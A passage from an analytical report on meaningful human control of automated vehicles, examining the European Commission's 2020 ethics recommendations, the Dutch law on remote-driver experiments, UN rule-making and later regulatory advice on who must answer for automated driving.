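The general theory still has implications for pods. Calvert and colleagues say that an employee of a back-up control centre could satisfy the tracing condition. According to the synthesis, this person would need practical skill in handling the pods, theoretical knowledge of how they work, and an understanding that others may hold her responsible for what the pods do. The system would also have to suit her abilities. Santoni de Sio and colleagues note that a remote operator could take over tasks that the person in the vehicle was never taught, but warn that she might face new and increasingly complex tasks herself.

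The supervisor's reasons are likely to be among those the pod has to track. A child on a street moves, unlike the crater in the Mars vehicle example, so the pod cannot wait for the supervisor's instruction to brake. It has to follow her more distal reason, that nobody should get hurt, without her help. One way to build in this reason is to make the vehicle more cautious in general. A white paper from SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, gives the example of an update that lowers a vehicle's maximum speed and makes it keep a larger distance from others.

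The supervisor can contribute more once the pod has stopped. Suppose a parked van blocks its lane, and the pod can get past only by crossing a solid line. She could judge whether this is necessary and proportionate, and explain her decision afterwards. Mecacci and colleagues suggest that if a person is meaningfully in control when an automated vehicle has to break the law, the case can be treated much like a human driver's. They do not discuss supervisors in this context, and their four levels have no place for one. She might share level 2 with the passengers, but then someone would have to decide whose wishes prevail if a passenger is in a hurry and she thinks it safer to wait.

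Automated metros give some idea of the conditions under which supervision works. Calvert and colleagues report that 42 cities had a total of 64 fully automated metros in 2018. They know of no major accident caused primarily by an automation failure, although they note that systematic data are limited. Control rooms monitor these trains continuously, but the tracks are also separate from other traffic, and some stations have double doors between platform and train. Metros are therefore a good model for pods only if the pods run on their own tracks, away from cyclists.

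Experience at sea and in the air is less encouraging. Ship's officers who use dynamic positioning, which holds a vessel in place automatically, described their work as "99% boredom and 1% panic". When something went wrong, many alarms sounded at once and the officers struggled to get an overview. Calvert and colleagues see this as poor compliance with the tracing condition. They also cite studies from 2013 and 2014 in which the accident rate for unmanned aircraft was about 100 times that of piloted general aircraft, which they attribute mainly to badly designed controls and interfaces. These cases cast doubt on the hope expressed in the white paper that supervisors in a control room would work without time pressure.

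Calvert and colleagues conclude that people who have been out of the loop need displays that give them "status at a glance". They also want vehicles that can bring themselves to a safe state, and emergency services that can arrive quickly. Quick emergency response matters especially for a pod with no staff on board. They cite a review of 100 shipping accidents, which found that ships without crews would probably run aground less often, but with worse consequences because nobody would be there to respond.

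Their chapter applies its framework to drivers who play video games, driver training and self-learning cars, but not to pods. In the same year, van Dam (2024), a master's student at Delft's industrial design faculty, studied a related form of transport in *Designing the future role of human operators in an autonomous bus system*. Van Dam worked with Royal Schiphol Group on buses for the airside of Amsterdam's airport, and the thesis supervisors had not belonged to the project team. The airside is closed to ordinary traffic, so people who supervise buses there would not face the mixed city streets for which the project had wanted a theory of control.

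## The European Commission's 2020 report on the ethics of automated vehicles

While the Delft project was still running, Santoni de Sio was also rapporteur, the member who usually leads the drafting, for a group of 14 experts advising the European Commission. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) made 20 recommendations to companies, governments and researchers. Several resemble the project's ideas, but a shared author does not establish that they came from the project.

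### The expert group and its mandate

The initiative came from the Ethics Task Force, which EU member states set up after a meeting of transport ministers, the Commission and industry in Frankfurt in September 2017. The task force wanted a European discussion of the ethics of automated driving. The Commission announced an expert group in 2018 and established it in 2019. According to Parlementaire Monitor's *Horizon 2020 Commission Expert Group to advise on specific ethical issues* (2019), a copy of the Commission's register entry, the group was informal and temporary. The Commission chose the group's members from a database of experts who had answered an open call.

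Santoni de Sio (2021), in *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles*, lists the members' fields:

| Field | Members |
|---|---|
| Philosophy | David Černý, John Danaher, Filippo Santoni de Sio (rapporteur), Stavroula Tsinorema |
| Transport engineering | Tatiana Kovacikova, Miloš Mladenović, Paula Palade, Nick Reed |
| Law | Nathalie Devillier, Sandra Wachter |
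| Psychology | Jean-François Bonnefon (chair), Marieke Martens |
| Data science | Veronica Johansson |
| Social science | Karolina Zawieska |

The experts spoke for themselves, not for the Commission or their employers. Between June 2019 and June 2020 they held six formal meetings, including a workshop where researchers, policymakers and people from industry could propose changes to a draft. *EU Commission Expert Group to advise on specific ethical issues* (Mladenović, 2021) describes the process as translation between disciplines.

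The group's mission was to help address ethical concerns so that the public would accept and trust automated vehicles. That mission largely presupposed a transition to such vehicles. Bonnefon and colleagues also wanted a safe transition, but they rejected the "solutionist" view that technological progress alone would bring safer roads, lower emissions and better access to transport.

### Twenty recommendations

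The recommendations fall into three chapters: road safety (1 to 6), data and algorithms (7 to 15) and responsibility (16 to 20). The group based them on eight principles drawn from the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, including dignity, justice and personal autonomy.

The group's minimum safety requirement is that automated vehicles cause no more physical harm than conventional driving. Every new model or update must meet this requirement separately. No category of road user may end up at greater risk. The 2016 white paper had raised the same concern about policies that save motorists by putting pedestrians at greater risk.

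Recommendation 5 would also use automated vehicles to reduce existing inequalities between road users. If cyclists accounted for 10% of the time people spend on the road but 25% of the deaths, for example, makers could program cars to slow down near cyclists and give them more room, provided this did not increase the total harm to other road users. The group treats crash dilemmas as an extreme case of the problem of distributing risk fairly. If a car has distributed risk fairly and followed the other principles up to the crash, and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma, its behaviour is acceptable by default.

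The chapter on data covers privacy, consent, discrimination and the auditing of algorithms. It also recommends making automated decisions easier to explain (recommendation 14) and teaching the public about data and AI (recommendation 15), both of which matter for human control.

### When a person should take over

In Recommendation 2, Bonnefon and colleagues ask manufacturers to design vehicles that prevent unsafe use, because some people will inevitably misuse them, deliberately or not. A handover has to give the driver enough time to regain awareness of the traffic, and manufacturers should always avoid sudden requests to take over. The group cites a simulator study in which drivers had two seconds to react to a failure just before a curve, and none kept the car on the road. In another simulator study, professional drivers in truck platoons responded well to timely requests in non-critical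 situations. Users who had a fair opportunity to drive safely still bear some responsibility for obvious misuse.

Recommendation 4 concerns traffic rules. A car may sometimes have to break one for the sake of safety, for example by mounting a kerb to let an emergency vehicle pass. The group gives policymakers three options to consider:

- change the rule so that the car can act safely without breaking it;
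- have the car hand over control so that a person can decide;
- let the car break the rule if it can explain why, and leave the courts to judge whether safety justified it.

The person who decides could be the user, a remote operator or an employee in a control centre who authorises the manoeuvre. This gives the supervisor of a pod a role that the project's later paper on mixed traffic left out. The person deciding must have enough time and information, and must never be given a task for which people are unsuited or untrained. Because drivers can take so long to resume control, the need for enough time rules out the second option in many urgent cases.

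The group does not accept comfort or efficiency as a reason to break a rule. Mecacci and colleagues were less strict in 2023, when they suggested that a system could permit some speeding where the risk is low.

### Five kinds of responsibility

The last chapter starts from the view that automation redistributes responsibility among people rather than reducing it. Bonnefon and colleagues distinguish five kinds of responsibility and make one recommendation for each. Two of the kinds, obligation and virtue, concern the future, and the other three concern past events.

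| No. | Kind | How a gap arises | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Obligation | the technology is new and nobody has specified who must do what | a shared map of everyone's duties |
| 17 | Virtue | organisations fail to build and reward a culture of responsibility | training, and rewards for people who take responsibility |
| 18 | Accountability | there is no forum where people have to explain what happened | such forums, and developers who can answer in them |
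| 19 | Culpability | it is unclear who was responsible for an error | clear chains of responsibility |
| 20 | Legal liability | the law is incomplete or people exploit loopholes | fair liability rules, possibly with new insurance systems |

The Delft project's four gaps overlap substantially with the expert group's types of responsibility. The group divides active responsibility into obligation and virtue, treats public accountability as one form of accountability, and adds liability, which mainly concerns compensation for victims.

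Dividing active responsibility into two parts is useful because each needs a different remedy. Telling a driver to look out for cyclists helps if she did not know it was her job, but not if she cannot stay alert for hours. The group counts this inability as a virtue gap, which is an odd name because good character does not give people an attention span they lack.

The recommendations ask different things of each audience:

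- **Makers and operators** should train their developers, reward employees who take responsibility, and be able to explain sensitive decisions by their vehicles to the public. They should not deploy technology that the people in their organisations cannot handle.
- **Governments** should set up forums where everyone involved can agree on their duties, fund interdisciplinary research centres, and write fair liability rules. They should also work with makers to adapt driver training and licensing.
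- **Researchers** should study when it is fair to blame someone for what an automated vehicle does, and how to design organisations and technology so that somebody can still answer for it.

A shared map of duties would address the Dutch driving examiners' complaint that nobody is responsible for explaining driver assistance to car buyers. But the group calls all these actions suggested first steps and leaves others to decide how and when to implement them.

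### Meaningful human control under other names

The report uses the phrase "meaningful human control" only in three endnotes, in the titles of Delft publications. It does not present tracking and tracing as conditions of control. The group wants algorithmic outcomes to be "traceable", meaning that people can find out how a system reached a decision, whereas the Delft tracing condition requires somebody to understand the system and answer for it.

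Recommendation 19 includes the tracing condition without naming it. For every organisation, network and technology involved, at least one person should have "sufficient power, knowledge, and expertise about the system" and be sufficiently aware that others may blame them if something goes wrong. The endnote cites Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's 2018 paper. Because the same person needs both knowledge and moral awareness, the recommendation is closer to the 2018 theory than the project's own evaluation cascade is, since the cascade can combine different people's scores.

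Recommendation 19's requirement of power goes beyond the 2018 definition. Suppose an engineer knows that a car fails to detect some cyclists and feels answerable for the consequences, but has no authority to delay its release. She arguably satisfies tracing, but she does not satisfy Recommendation 19. The added requirement is an improvement because blaming her would be scapegoating. Bonnefon and colleagues also warn against blaming individual developers for their employers' choices.

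Recommendation 18 is less closely connected to tracking. It requires that people be able to explain each of the system's actions by the choices of at least one person involved in its design, control or use. The endnote here cites Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's paper on dual-mode vehicles. But a car can meet this requirement and still fail to track the relevant reasons. If a maker saves money by fitting a sensor that misses cyclists, an investigator can explain a collision by that decision, but the car still fails to respond to the cyclist's safety, which the driver and the public authority presumably cared about.

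### Santoni de Sio's own reading

In his 2021 article, Santoni de Sio used the recommendations to argue that the ethics of transportation should become its own discipline, like medical ethics. He regrouped the recommendations under eight philosophical themes and noted that his discussion did not necessarily reflect the whole group's view.

| Theme | Recommendations he discusses |
|---|---|
| Responsible innovation | the guiding principles behind all 20 |
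| Justice on the road | 5, 6 |
| Road safety | 1, 3, 12 |
| Safety and freedom | 2 |
| Meaningful human control | 2, 4, 15, 17 |
| Privacy | 7 to 10, 15 |
| Fairness in the use of data | 11, 13 |
| Responsibility | 14, 16 to 20 |

In discussing meaningful human control (MHC), he returns to the Tesla crash of 2016 and the Uber crash of 2018. He argues that the cars responded less to their drivers' intentions than to the goals of the manufacturers and regulators who had allowed them on the road, and that it is therefore more legitimate to regard the manufacturers and regulators as in control than the drivers. The Delft study of these crashes, which he co-wrote, had concluded that nobody had MHC. The two views are compatible if the manufacturers and regulators had more control than the drivers but still not enough for MHC.

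Santoni de Sio then connects the theory to the recommendations. Systems have to suit their users' abilities, which requires safe design (2) as well as education and training (15 and 17). He interprets the three options for traffic rules in Recommendation 4 as three ways to assign control:

- If the car hands over the decision, control lies with the person in the car or a supervisor.
- If the car decides, its makers must be able to demonstrate that the decision follows the same principles and reasoning as a responsible person's would.
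- If the government changes the rule, control moves to the legislator and, through the legislator, to the citizens.

This interpretation adds to the report by making clear that a car can break a rule, or follow a new one, with nobody at the wheel and still be under human control. It does not help policymakers choose between the options, which the expert group had left to further study.

Surprisingly, he does not connect Recommendations 18 and 19 to the theory, although their wording is the closest to it. He discusses them under responsibility and does not mention tracing. His account of human control relies entirely on responsiveness to reasons, the idea behind tracking, which is far less evident in the text of the recommendations than tracing is.

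### How much came from Delft

There is good evidence that Delft research reached the expert group. Santoni de Sio was the group's rapporteur, and the report lists his white paper among seven key documents. Nine of the report's 70 endnotes cite work by him or other members of the project team. The cited works include the study of three crashes, the count of drivers' tasks, and the paper on four responsibility gaps, which was still forthcoming.

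Santoni de Sio wrote the report with thirteen other people, and many of its ideas had sources other than the Delft programme. Bonnefon was known for his research on crash dilemmas. Danaher had written about robots and a "retribution gap", and the group cites him when it warns against scapegoating. Santoni de Sio credits the five kinds of responsibility to a paper by van de Poel and Sand. Responsible innovation, the approach behind the white paper, also appeared in earlier European documents on AI. The Ethics Task Force had already agreed with the white paper that crash dilemmas should not dominate the debate. The evidence on handovers comes from other human-factors research, and the platooning study is not the one from Delft.

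The evidence that the Delft programme influenced the report is strongest for Recommendation 19, which contains a distinctive requirement and cites the paper that introduced it. Without Santoni de Sio, the group would probably still have warned against sudden handovers, but it might not have asked every organisation to have a person with both technical knowledge and moral awareness.

This influence comes more from the theory the project started from than from the project itself. The report uses the team's own research mostly to support general points, such as the claim in Recommendation 17 that users may lack the skills or motivation for their new role. The proximity scale, the evaluation cascade and the core components do not appear. The experts may have thought such methods too technical for a broad policy document, but a government that relied on the report alone would not learn about them.

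### Criticism and follow-up

In *Ethics of automated vehicles* (2020), the European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, welcomed the research but wanted the group to take a stronger stance on how safe automated vehicles must be. The council had called for them to be at least as good as most safe drivers. The group had asked only that they do no more harm than a benchmark based on conventional driving, and it left others to define that benchmark. If they base it on the average driver, it will reflect people who are drunk, tired or speeding, and a car could meet it while driving worse than a careful person.

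Fossa, Arrigoni and colleagues (2022), engineers and philosophers in Milan, found a different problem when they tried to apply the report. *Operationalising the Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* describes the report as timely and generally acceptable but ambiguous in places. Its main example is personal autonomy, which the report defines partly as people's capacity to decide about their movements and set their own ends. Full automation seems to promote this by giving passengers free time and letting people who cannot drive use cars, but it also removes human judgement from the journey. Fossa and colleagues mention a speed control system that nobody could override, even in an emergency.

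The theory of MHC is only a partial answer, because it does not specify when a car may overrule its passengers. In the 2021 article, Santoni de Sio doubted that freedom was a strong objection to simple devices that only prevent speeding or drunk driving. Two years later, in the paper on mixed traffic, he and his co-authors listed autonomy and freedom among the values that such devices could harm.

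To make the recommendations easier to apply, Fossa and colleagues proposed starting from a single function of the car and using flowcharts and checklists to identify the ethical issues it raises. They accepted that this may miss problems caused by several functions interacting. *Driving case study*, which applied the report to a particular case, also found that the report offered "initial guidance" but that engineers and companies would need further discussion to apply it meaningfully. It suggested that companies first make their engineers aware of the recommendations on responsibility, then work out with the rest of the industry how to comply.

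Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledged that they had not covered environmental sustainability, employment or access to transport, although they considered these at least as important as the subjects they had chosen.

The Commission published the report on 18 September 2020. Connected Automated Driving's *New recommendations for a safe and ethical transition towards driverless mobility published* (2020) quotes Mariya Gabriel, the commissioner responsible for research, who welcomed the report and encouraged researchers, policymakers and companies to follow up on its recommendations. Her statement did not commit the Commission to new rules. The experts hoped that a planned European partnership on connected and automated mobility would take up many of their proposals. The partnership was to bring companies and other organisations together around a common research agenda that included ethical issues.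 It could support research on handovers or accountability, but only legislation or approval rules could require a manufacturer to have someone who understands its vehicles and answers for them.

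## Dutch and UN rules and later advice to regulators

The Delft researchers believe their findings also reached people who write binding rules. In the 2022 synthesis, Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe their methods as a powerful channel of communication through which stakeholders carried the findings into their own fields, and they give three examples: the Commission's expert group, the harmonisation of vehicle regulations at the United Nations, and the Dutch law on experiments with self-driving vehicles. The endnotes of the expert group's report support the first example. The synthesis cites no document for the other two and does not say which provision the project affected. The researchers also acknowledge that they had not specifically addressed how institutions could adopt the framework.

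### What the Dutch law requires of an experiment

From July 2015, the vehicle authority RDW could let companies test automated vehicles on Dutch public roads with a driver on board. The experiments law, published in full in the Staatsblad as *Wet van 26 september 2018 tot wijziging van de Wegenverkeerswet 1994* (2018), also allowed tests of vehicles whose driver is elsewhere. It took effect on 1 July 2019, according to a study among the papers of the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2019). Just before that date, a ministerial regulation in the Staatscourant (2019) set out the permit procedure. The RDW still handled trials with a driver in the vehicle, and the ministry handled those without one, according to the RDW slides *Ontheffing en vergunning voor praktijkproeven* (van der Stoep, 2021).

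A company that wants to run such an experiment needs a permit from the infrastructure minister, who first consults the justice minister. The permit lasts at most three years and has to specify, among other things:

- the roads, the period, the times of day and the weather in which the vehicles may drive;
- the rules from which they are exempt, and on what conditions;
- the safety measures, and how the minister can monitor and evaluate the experiment;
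- who the driver is and where the driver is;
- how many vehicles the driver may drive at the same time.

The minister can refuse a permit if the experiment contributes too little to innovation in road safety, sustainability or traffic flow. No permit can waive Articles 5 and 6 of the Road Traffic Act, which prohibit endangering others on the road and causing a serious accident through one's own fault.

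The government described how an experiment is prepared in its explanatory memorandum to the lower house (Tweede Kamer, *Memorie van toelichting*, 2017). The applicant submits an analysis of how the system might fail and what would happen if it did. The RDW tests the vehicle on a closed site and looks at the roads where it will drive, and the road authority must consent. The road-safety institute SWOV can advise on behaviour and safety. Anyone who runs an experiment without a permit, or breaks its conditions, risks up to two months' detention or a fine, then at most €4,100.

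The 2016 white paper recommended special testing zones. The law instead allows experiments in principle anywhere in the country, with the roads specified in each permit.

### What it requires of the driver

The driver has to be a human being who monitors the vehicle permanently and can always intervene. According to the Tweede Kamer memorandum, neither the Road Traffic Act nor the international road traffic conventions had ever said that a driver must sit in the vehicle, because no one had needed to consider a driver anywhere else. A remote driver therefore has the same duties and the same civil and criminal liability as any other driver, and must hold a licence and be sober.

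Some of these duties work differently when the driver is far away. The ban on drink-driving still applies, but the ban on leaving the scene of an accident cannot, because a remote driver was never at the scene. A remote driver can obey the duty to show an inspector the vehicle's papers, but people at the scene of a collision would still not learn who insures the vehicle. In such cases the permit can include a condition, such as displaying this information on the vehicle. An exemption is necessary only where a rule would make the experiment impossible.

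In answers to the Eerste Kamer, the government added that drivers must know the system they are working with. Their names appear in the permit.

These requirements come close to the tracing condition of meaningful human control (MHC), because one identifiable person knows the system and is legally answerable for what it does. They do not fully match it, since a person can be liable without understanding what others may fairly expect of her. However, a driver who has agreed to be named in a permit has at least had reason to think about those expectations.

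The law is much further from the Delft theory in its idea of control. It requires operational control, meaning that a driver can take command of the vehicle at any moment. Under the theory, this is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful human control. In parliament, members of the Christian Democratic party CDA asked who is liable if the remote driver is unable to intervene. In the Tweede Kamer's *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2018), the minister replied that the bill is based on the driver having the car in his power at all times, even when it drives itself. She also pointed to the safety measures required in each permit. She thus assumed that the situation the members asked about would not arise. If it does, the driver may be liable for something he could not have prevented.

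This becomes more likely as the number of vehicles per driver increases. Suppose each pod needs its driver's full attention 5% of the time, independently of the others. If a driver in charge of five pods is busy with one, the chance that at least one of the other four also needs her is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The law requires the permit to set a number of vehicles per driver but provides no method for choosing it. The project's tools for comparing a task with a person's abilities could have helped with that choice.

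According to a later government policy paper among the Eerste Kamer documents, the law is inadequate for the tests that manufacturers and authorities wanted to run before type approval, because it covers only vehicles without a driver on board.

### Whether the project influenced the law

Given the dates, the project is unlikely to have shaped the law's main requirement. The ministry held a public consultation on a draft from 7 June to 1 September 2016, before the project began. The consultation text on Internetconsultatie.nl already said that there must be a driver who can influence how the vehicle drives. The government sent the bill to its legal adviser, the Council of State, on 3 March 2017, and the Council gave its opinion on 23 June (Raad van State, 2017). The team's first papers on driving appeared in 2018.

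The memorandum derives the requirement from a source outside Delft, the Vienna and Geneva conventions, which the government took to require a driver able to control the vehicle at all times. The government added the clause that most resembles tracing, on naming the driver and his location, in response to a complaint from the Public Prosecution Service that it could not tell who would count as the driver. The law does not use the term "meaningful human control" or refer to tracking or tracing.

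An earlier or more informal influence remains possible. The road authority Rijkswaterstaat had commissioned the 2016 white paper, and the memorandum lists an unnamed university among those who responded to the consultation. The project could also have affected how officials apply the law. The RDW and SWOV, both project partners, help assess applications, and the team gave the RDW a presentation in 2018. These contacts make it plausible that officials heard of the project's ideas, but do not show that the ideas changed any permit.

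The claim about the United Nations is harder to assess because two UN forums deal with automated driving. The Global Forum on Road Traffic Safety is responsible for the conventions, and therefore for the rules on what a driver has to do. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations sets technical requirements for vehicles, which also apply in the EU. The synthesis appears to refer to the World Forum.

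In 2018 the minister told the Tweede Kamer that the Netherlands supplied the vice-chair of an informal group on whether to amend the conventions, and was helping to write a UN resolution on introducing automated vehicles. According to the answers to the Eerste Kamer, the government also used experience from Dutch experiments in the development of international rules. Delft findings could have reached international rule-makers the same way, through the ministry or the RDW. Confirming this would require evidence such as a Dutch proposal that draws on the project, and Santoni de Sio and colleagues do not mention one.

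| Destination | What the documents support | What remains an assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's expert group | a shared member, citations and a distinctive recommendation | little |
| Dutch experiments law | contact with bodies that help to assess permits | any effect on the law or a permit |
| UN vehicle regulations | Dutch participation, informed by Dutch experiments | that Delft findings were part of it |

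### Adding the vehicle and the road

After the project ended, its engineers addressed regulators more directly. In their 2024 chapter, Calvert and colleagues argue that earlier work on meaningful human control had concentrated on people and neglected the vehicle and the infrastructure, so they extend the proximity scale to three layers. Each layer has one row for reasons and another for whatever acts on those reasons, both running from distal to proximal.

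| Layer | Where people's reasons enter | What acts on them |
|---|---|---|
| People | values and norms, then plans, then intentions | society, then designers, policymakers and police, then drivers and passengers |
| Vehicle | operational design domain (ODD) and legislation, then what the software optimises | the automated driving system, then driver assistance |
| Infrastructure | road design and the road's readiness for automation, then its physical state | traffic management centres, then traffic lights, signs and markings |

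In *Automated Vehicles*, Calvert, Johnsen and George present a simplified version for practitioners, using a car whose sensors work badly in low light to show how a reason passes through the layers. People do not want anyone to get hurt, so the designers restrict the ODD to daylight, and a law can prohibit using the car outside its ODD. If the car drives at dusk, an investigator can check whether the designers failed to set the limit, the lawmaker failed to prohibit driving outside it, or the software failed to keep to it.

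The new layers make it easier to include a road authority, which the earlier diagrams tended to leave in the background. They also blur the distinction between agents and equipment. According to the chapter, the components in the vehicle and infrastructure layers are not agents, but people work and make decisions in a traffic management centre. An analyst who treats the centre as equipment could overlook someone who ought to satisfy the tracing condition.

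### Who corrects the system

The layers describe a system at one moment, so Calvert and colleagues added a diagram of how it changes. The diagram centres on a car with automated driving software, a driver, or both. They distinguish two kinds of change. In "implicit proximal updating", the driver or the software learns from experience, for instance by keeping more distance after a near-collision. In "explicit distal updating", somebody outside the car changes the system on purpose, through a software update, a training course or a new rule.

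The chapter expresses the designers' aim in a short formula:

- reasons of the driving system → reasons of people + *b*

The arrow means that designers should bring the reasons built into the software as close as they can to people's reasons. The *b* is a safety buffer in case they have misjudged those reasons, which could be extra time for a handover or a request that the driver confirm a manoeuvre. It is not a number to calculate. How much the buffer helps depends on the person, since a driver who is watching a film may confirm any manoeuvre.

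Two cases from 2021 show how corrections come about. Mercedes-Benz discovered that some of its cars could show television and internet content to the driver while the car was moving. It reported itself to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, recalled the cars and changed the system. Tesla had allowed games on the central screen of moving cars since the end of 2020. Tesla said the games were only for passengers, but drivers could play them too. After critical media coverage, NHTSA opened an investigation covering more than half a million cars, and within about a week Tesla locked the games while the car was moving.

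Feedback from the road went straight to the designers in the first case, but in the second it went through the public and the regulator, and drivers could play for about a year before anything changed. The comparison is a good argument for a regulator who can act when a manufacturer does not. Calvert and colleagues point out that neither correction solved the underlying problem of inattention.

They see training as another form of correction. They cite an experiment by Shaw and colleagues in which people who had only read a manual took almost ten times as long to give the road their full attention as people with specific training. As a stopgap, they suggest a short course and a mock exam for everyone who buys an automated car.

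### A car behind double-parked vehicles

The white paper's best example resembles the case of the pod behind a parked van. Double-parked vehicles block an automated car, and its safety settings prevent it from crossing a solid line on its own. A traffic management centre can then allow it to cross in that situation, with due regard for safety.

The example is useful because it shows that following a rule can differ from following the reason for it. The line is there to keep cars away from oncoming traffic. If nothing is coming, crossing it endangers nobody, and the passengers and everyone waiting behind them want the car to move. A car that never crossed would fail to respond to those reasons, but one that crossed whenever something blocked its lane might fail to respond to a cyclist's need for safety. When a person gives permission to cross, that person judges which reasons apply, while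 the car still steers and brakes itself.

Tracing is more demanding because the operator who gives permission would need a current view of the oncoming lane. She would also have to know whether this model of car can detect a cyclist at that distance, and that people will hold her responsible if she is wrong. The white paper does not specify who is responsible for a collision during the manoeuvre. If she relies on the car to stop and the designers rely on her to check the lane, the gap between engineer and driver reappears.

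In the same situation, the Dutch experiments law would instead let the minister include a conditional exemption for crossing solid lines in the permit. The driver named in the permit would then decide on the spot whether to cross, and would remain bound by Article 5. An operator at a traffic centre could take over that decision only if the permit gave her a role. Arranging this takes longer than calling the centre, but everyone knows beforehand who is accountable.

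Permission is also a poor permanent solution. If cars get stuck in the same street every afternoon, the road authority could enforce the parking rules or change the line. In the diagram, the operator deals with the single case, and her reports give others a reason to update the system.

### An exercise for finding gaps

Calvert and colleagues want regulators to look for such problems before they occur. They propose what they call a substitution exercise, in which national or European authorities fill in the general framework with actual rules, systems and organisations. The authorities would do this in close consultation with manufacturers, drivers' organisations and other groups in society. It proceeds as follows:

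1. List the human reasons that matter for automated driving now and in one, two, five or more years. Check which of them appear in policy documents, and identify the people and organisations involved.
2. List the ODDs, laws, driving systems, road classifications and digital services that exist or are planned.
3. Draw the lines for tracking: does each reason reach the vehicle and the infrastructure?
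4. Draw the lines for tracing: who supervises what, from how close, and who is responsible?
5. Test the result with what-if scenarios, asking each time who would be morally responsible.

Applied to the blocked car, the exercise might produce something like this:

| Step | Finding | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | nobody should get hurt; traffic should keep moving | no policy says how long a stuck car may block a street |
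| Vehicle | the car never crosses a solid line by itself | it has no way to ask for permission |
| Infrastructure | the centre can send messages to cars | it has no camera in this street |
| Tracing | the operator knows the traffic rules | she does not know what this car can detect |
| What if a cyclist appears? | operator and designer each rely on the other | nobody clearly answers for the crossing |

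A different party is responsible for each gap, so a regulator could use the exercise to identify whom to contact. Its weakness is that the result depends on who takes part. The white paper mentions organisations that represent drivers, but cyclists and pedestrians would have to be included under "other societal organizations". If they are absent, their reasons may be left out of the first step, and the later steps cannot recover them. Calvert and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to find or solve every gap with this theoretical method.

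They hope the exercise will create support for regulation. Manufacturers and road authorities could then be required to build meaningful human control into their processes and report on it in an action plan, which investigators could consult after an accident. The chapter more firmly urges governments to consider making such processes mandatory and says manufacturers should have a "clear and enforceable" plan.

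The evidence for this is mixed. Calvert and colleagues refer to fatal accidents in which nobody had sufficient control. They also report that Google's test cars had three police-reportable accidents in about 2.2 million kilometres up to the end of 2015, or 1.36 per million kilometres, roughly a third of the rate for human drivers in the same area. Three accidents are too few to show much, and the cars had people on board who could take over. But a regulator who cares only about the number of crashes could reasonably ask whether an action plan would reduce it. The argument is stronger if the aim is for someone to be able to explain and answer for the crashes that do happen.

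### What present deployments lack

A year later, Calvert and Zgonnikov published a list of problems they considered urgent, drawn from their workshop with 11 experts. Their article dates the workshop to June 2025, four months after the article was published, so June 2024 seems more likely.

The experts thought that drivers' control at SAE levels 2 and 3 is often not meaningful. Many drivers overestimate the system, and some do not know which mode the car is in. Manufacturers add to the confusion when they overstate what their cars can do. The experts also found too few backup mechanisms for when the system or the driver fails, even though driver inattention is predictable. Competition, particularly in China and the United States, pushes companies to bring higher levels of automation to market before the rules are ready.

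The experts said that existing policies are often vague and that regulators interpret them differently. They also shared the doubts expressed in the 2016 white paper about simply designating someone as liable, and Calvert and Zgonnikov warn that the underlying problem may then persist. The remote driver in the minister's reply to the CDA is an example of such a designation.

Like the Dutch driving examiners, Calvert and Zgonnikov blur the SAE levels by describing a level 3 car as one that drives itself under human supervision. Regulators need to distinguish level 2 from level 3 because a driver who looks away is neglecting a duty at level 2 but may not be at level 3.

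The experts asked for three things:

- Learning communities, in which governments, manufacturers and researchers share knowledge about a particular use, such as trucking or public transport.
- Continuous assessment of drivers, with regular checks or short modules when the technology changes, and more use of simulators.
- Continuous safety certification of vehicles that also covers software updates, so that a car approved last year does not keep its approval after an update has changed how it behaves.

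Calvert and Zgonnikov add that authorities can no longer assess drivers and vehicles separately, since a car may be safe with a driver who knows its limits and dangerous with one who does not. This is their most useful point for a regulator, but it is hard to implement because licensing bodies test people and vehicle authorities test vehicles. A manufacturer's update could also oblige thousands of drivers to take a new course, and Calvert and Zgonnikov do not discuss who would pay for it.

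The workshop is weaker evidence that MHC is the remedy. The organisers opened with a presentation on MHC, and the participants then agreed that the concept had an essential role. Calvert and Zgonnikov say that people can recognise the problems without it. They claim that no other approach covers the problems as fully, but they do not compare MHC with any other approach.

Without a binding duty to inform drivers, little changed. In March 2018 the minister told the Tweede Kamer that manufacturers, importers and dealers should explain to drivers what a car can and cannot do, and that she was discussing this with importers and the motorists' association ANWB. Six months later, the Dutch driving examiners still thought that nobody had this task. The experts at the workshop again described a lack of clear communication about the limits of these systems.

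### Who must be able to answer for the vehicle

The rules of 2017 and 2018 and the later advice differ most clearly on who has to answer for an automated vehicle.

| Source | Who answers | What that person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch experiments law | a driver named in the permit, in a control room or elsewhere | knowledge of the system and the ability to intervene at any time |
| UN forum on the road traffic conventions, as the Dutch government reported in 2017 | someone who counts as the driver, inside or outside the vehicle | the ability to control the vehicle |
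| EU approval of cars for sale, as the minister described it in 2018 | the driver, because the approved systems only assisted | alertness, and information from the maker and dealer |
| Advice of 2024 and 2025 | anyone suitable in the chain, such as a driver, a designer or a control-centre employee | understanding of the system and of their own responsibility |

The rules provide certainty, because the police can look up the driver's name after an accident in a Dutch experiment. But they direct attention to the person nearest the controls, who may have had the least influence over what the software did. The minister said that the owner or manufacturer may also be liable, depending on the circumstances. That determines who may have to pay compensation, but it does not require anyone at the manufacturer to understand the system and feel answerable for it before an accident.

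The advice covers those people but does not require a manufacturer to identify them. A company could submit an action plan whose procedures have every department relying on another. Regulators could prevent this by asking for a name, as the Dutch permit does. For each function that can cause serious harm, the plan would name a person who knows its limits, has the authority to delay its release and has accepted responsibility for it. This would also meet the expert group's demand for someone with both power and knowledge.

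The government's 2017 memorandum to the Tweede Kamer mentions a more radical possibility, then under international discussion, that the manufacturer could count as the driver while its system is driving. This would place liability closer to the people who know how the system works. A particular person within the company would still have to meet the tracing condition.
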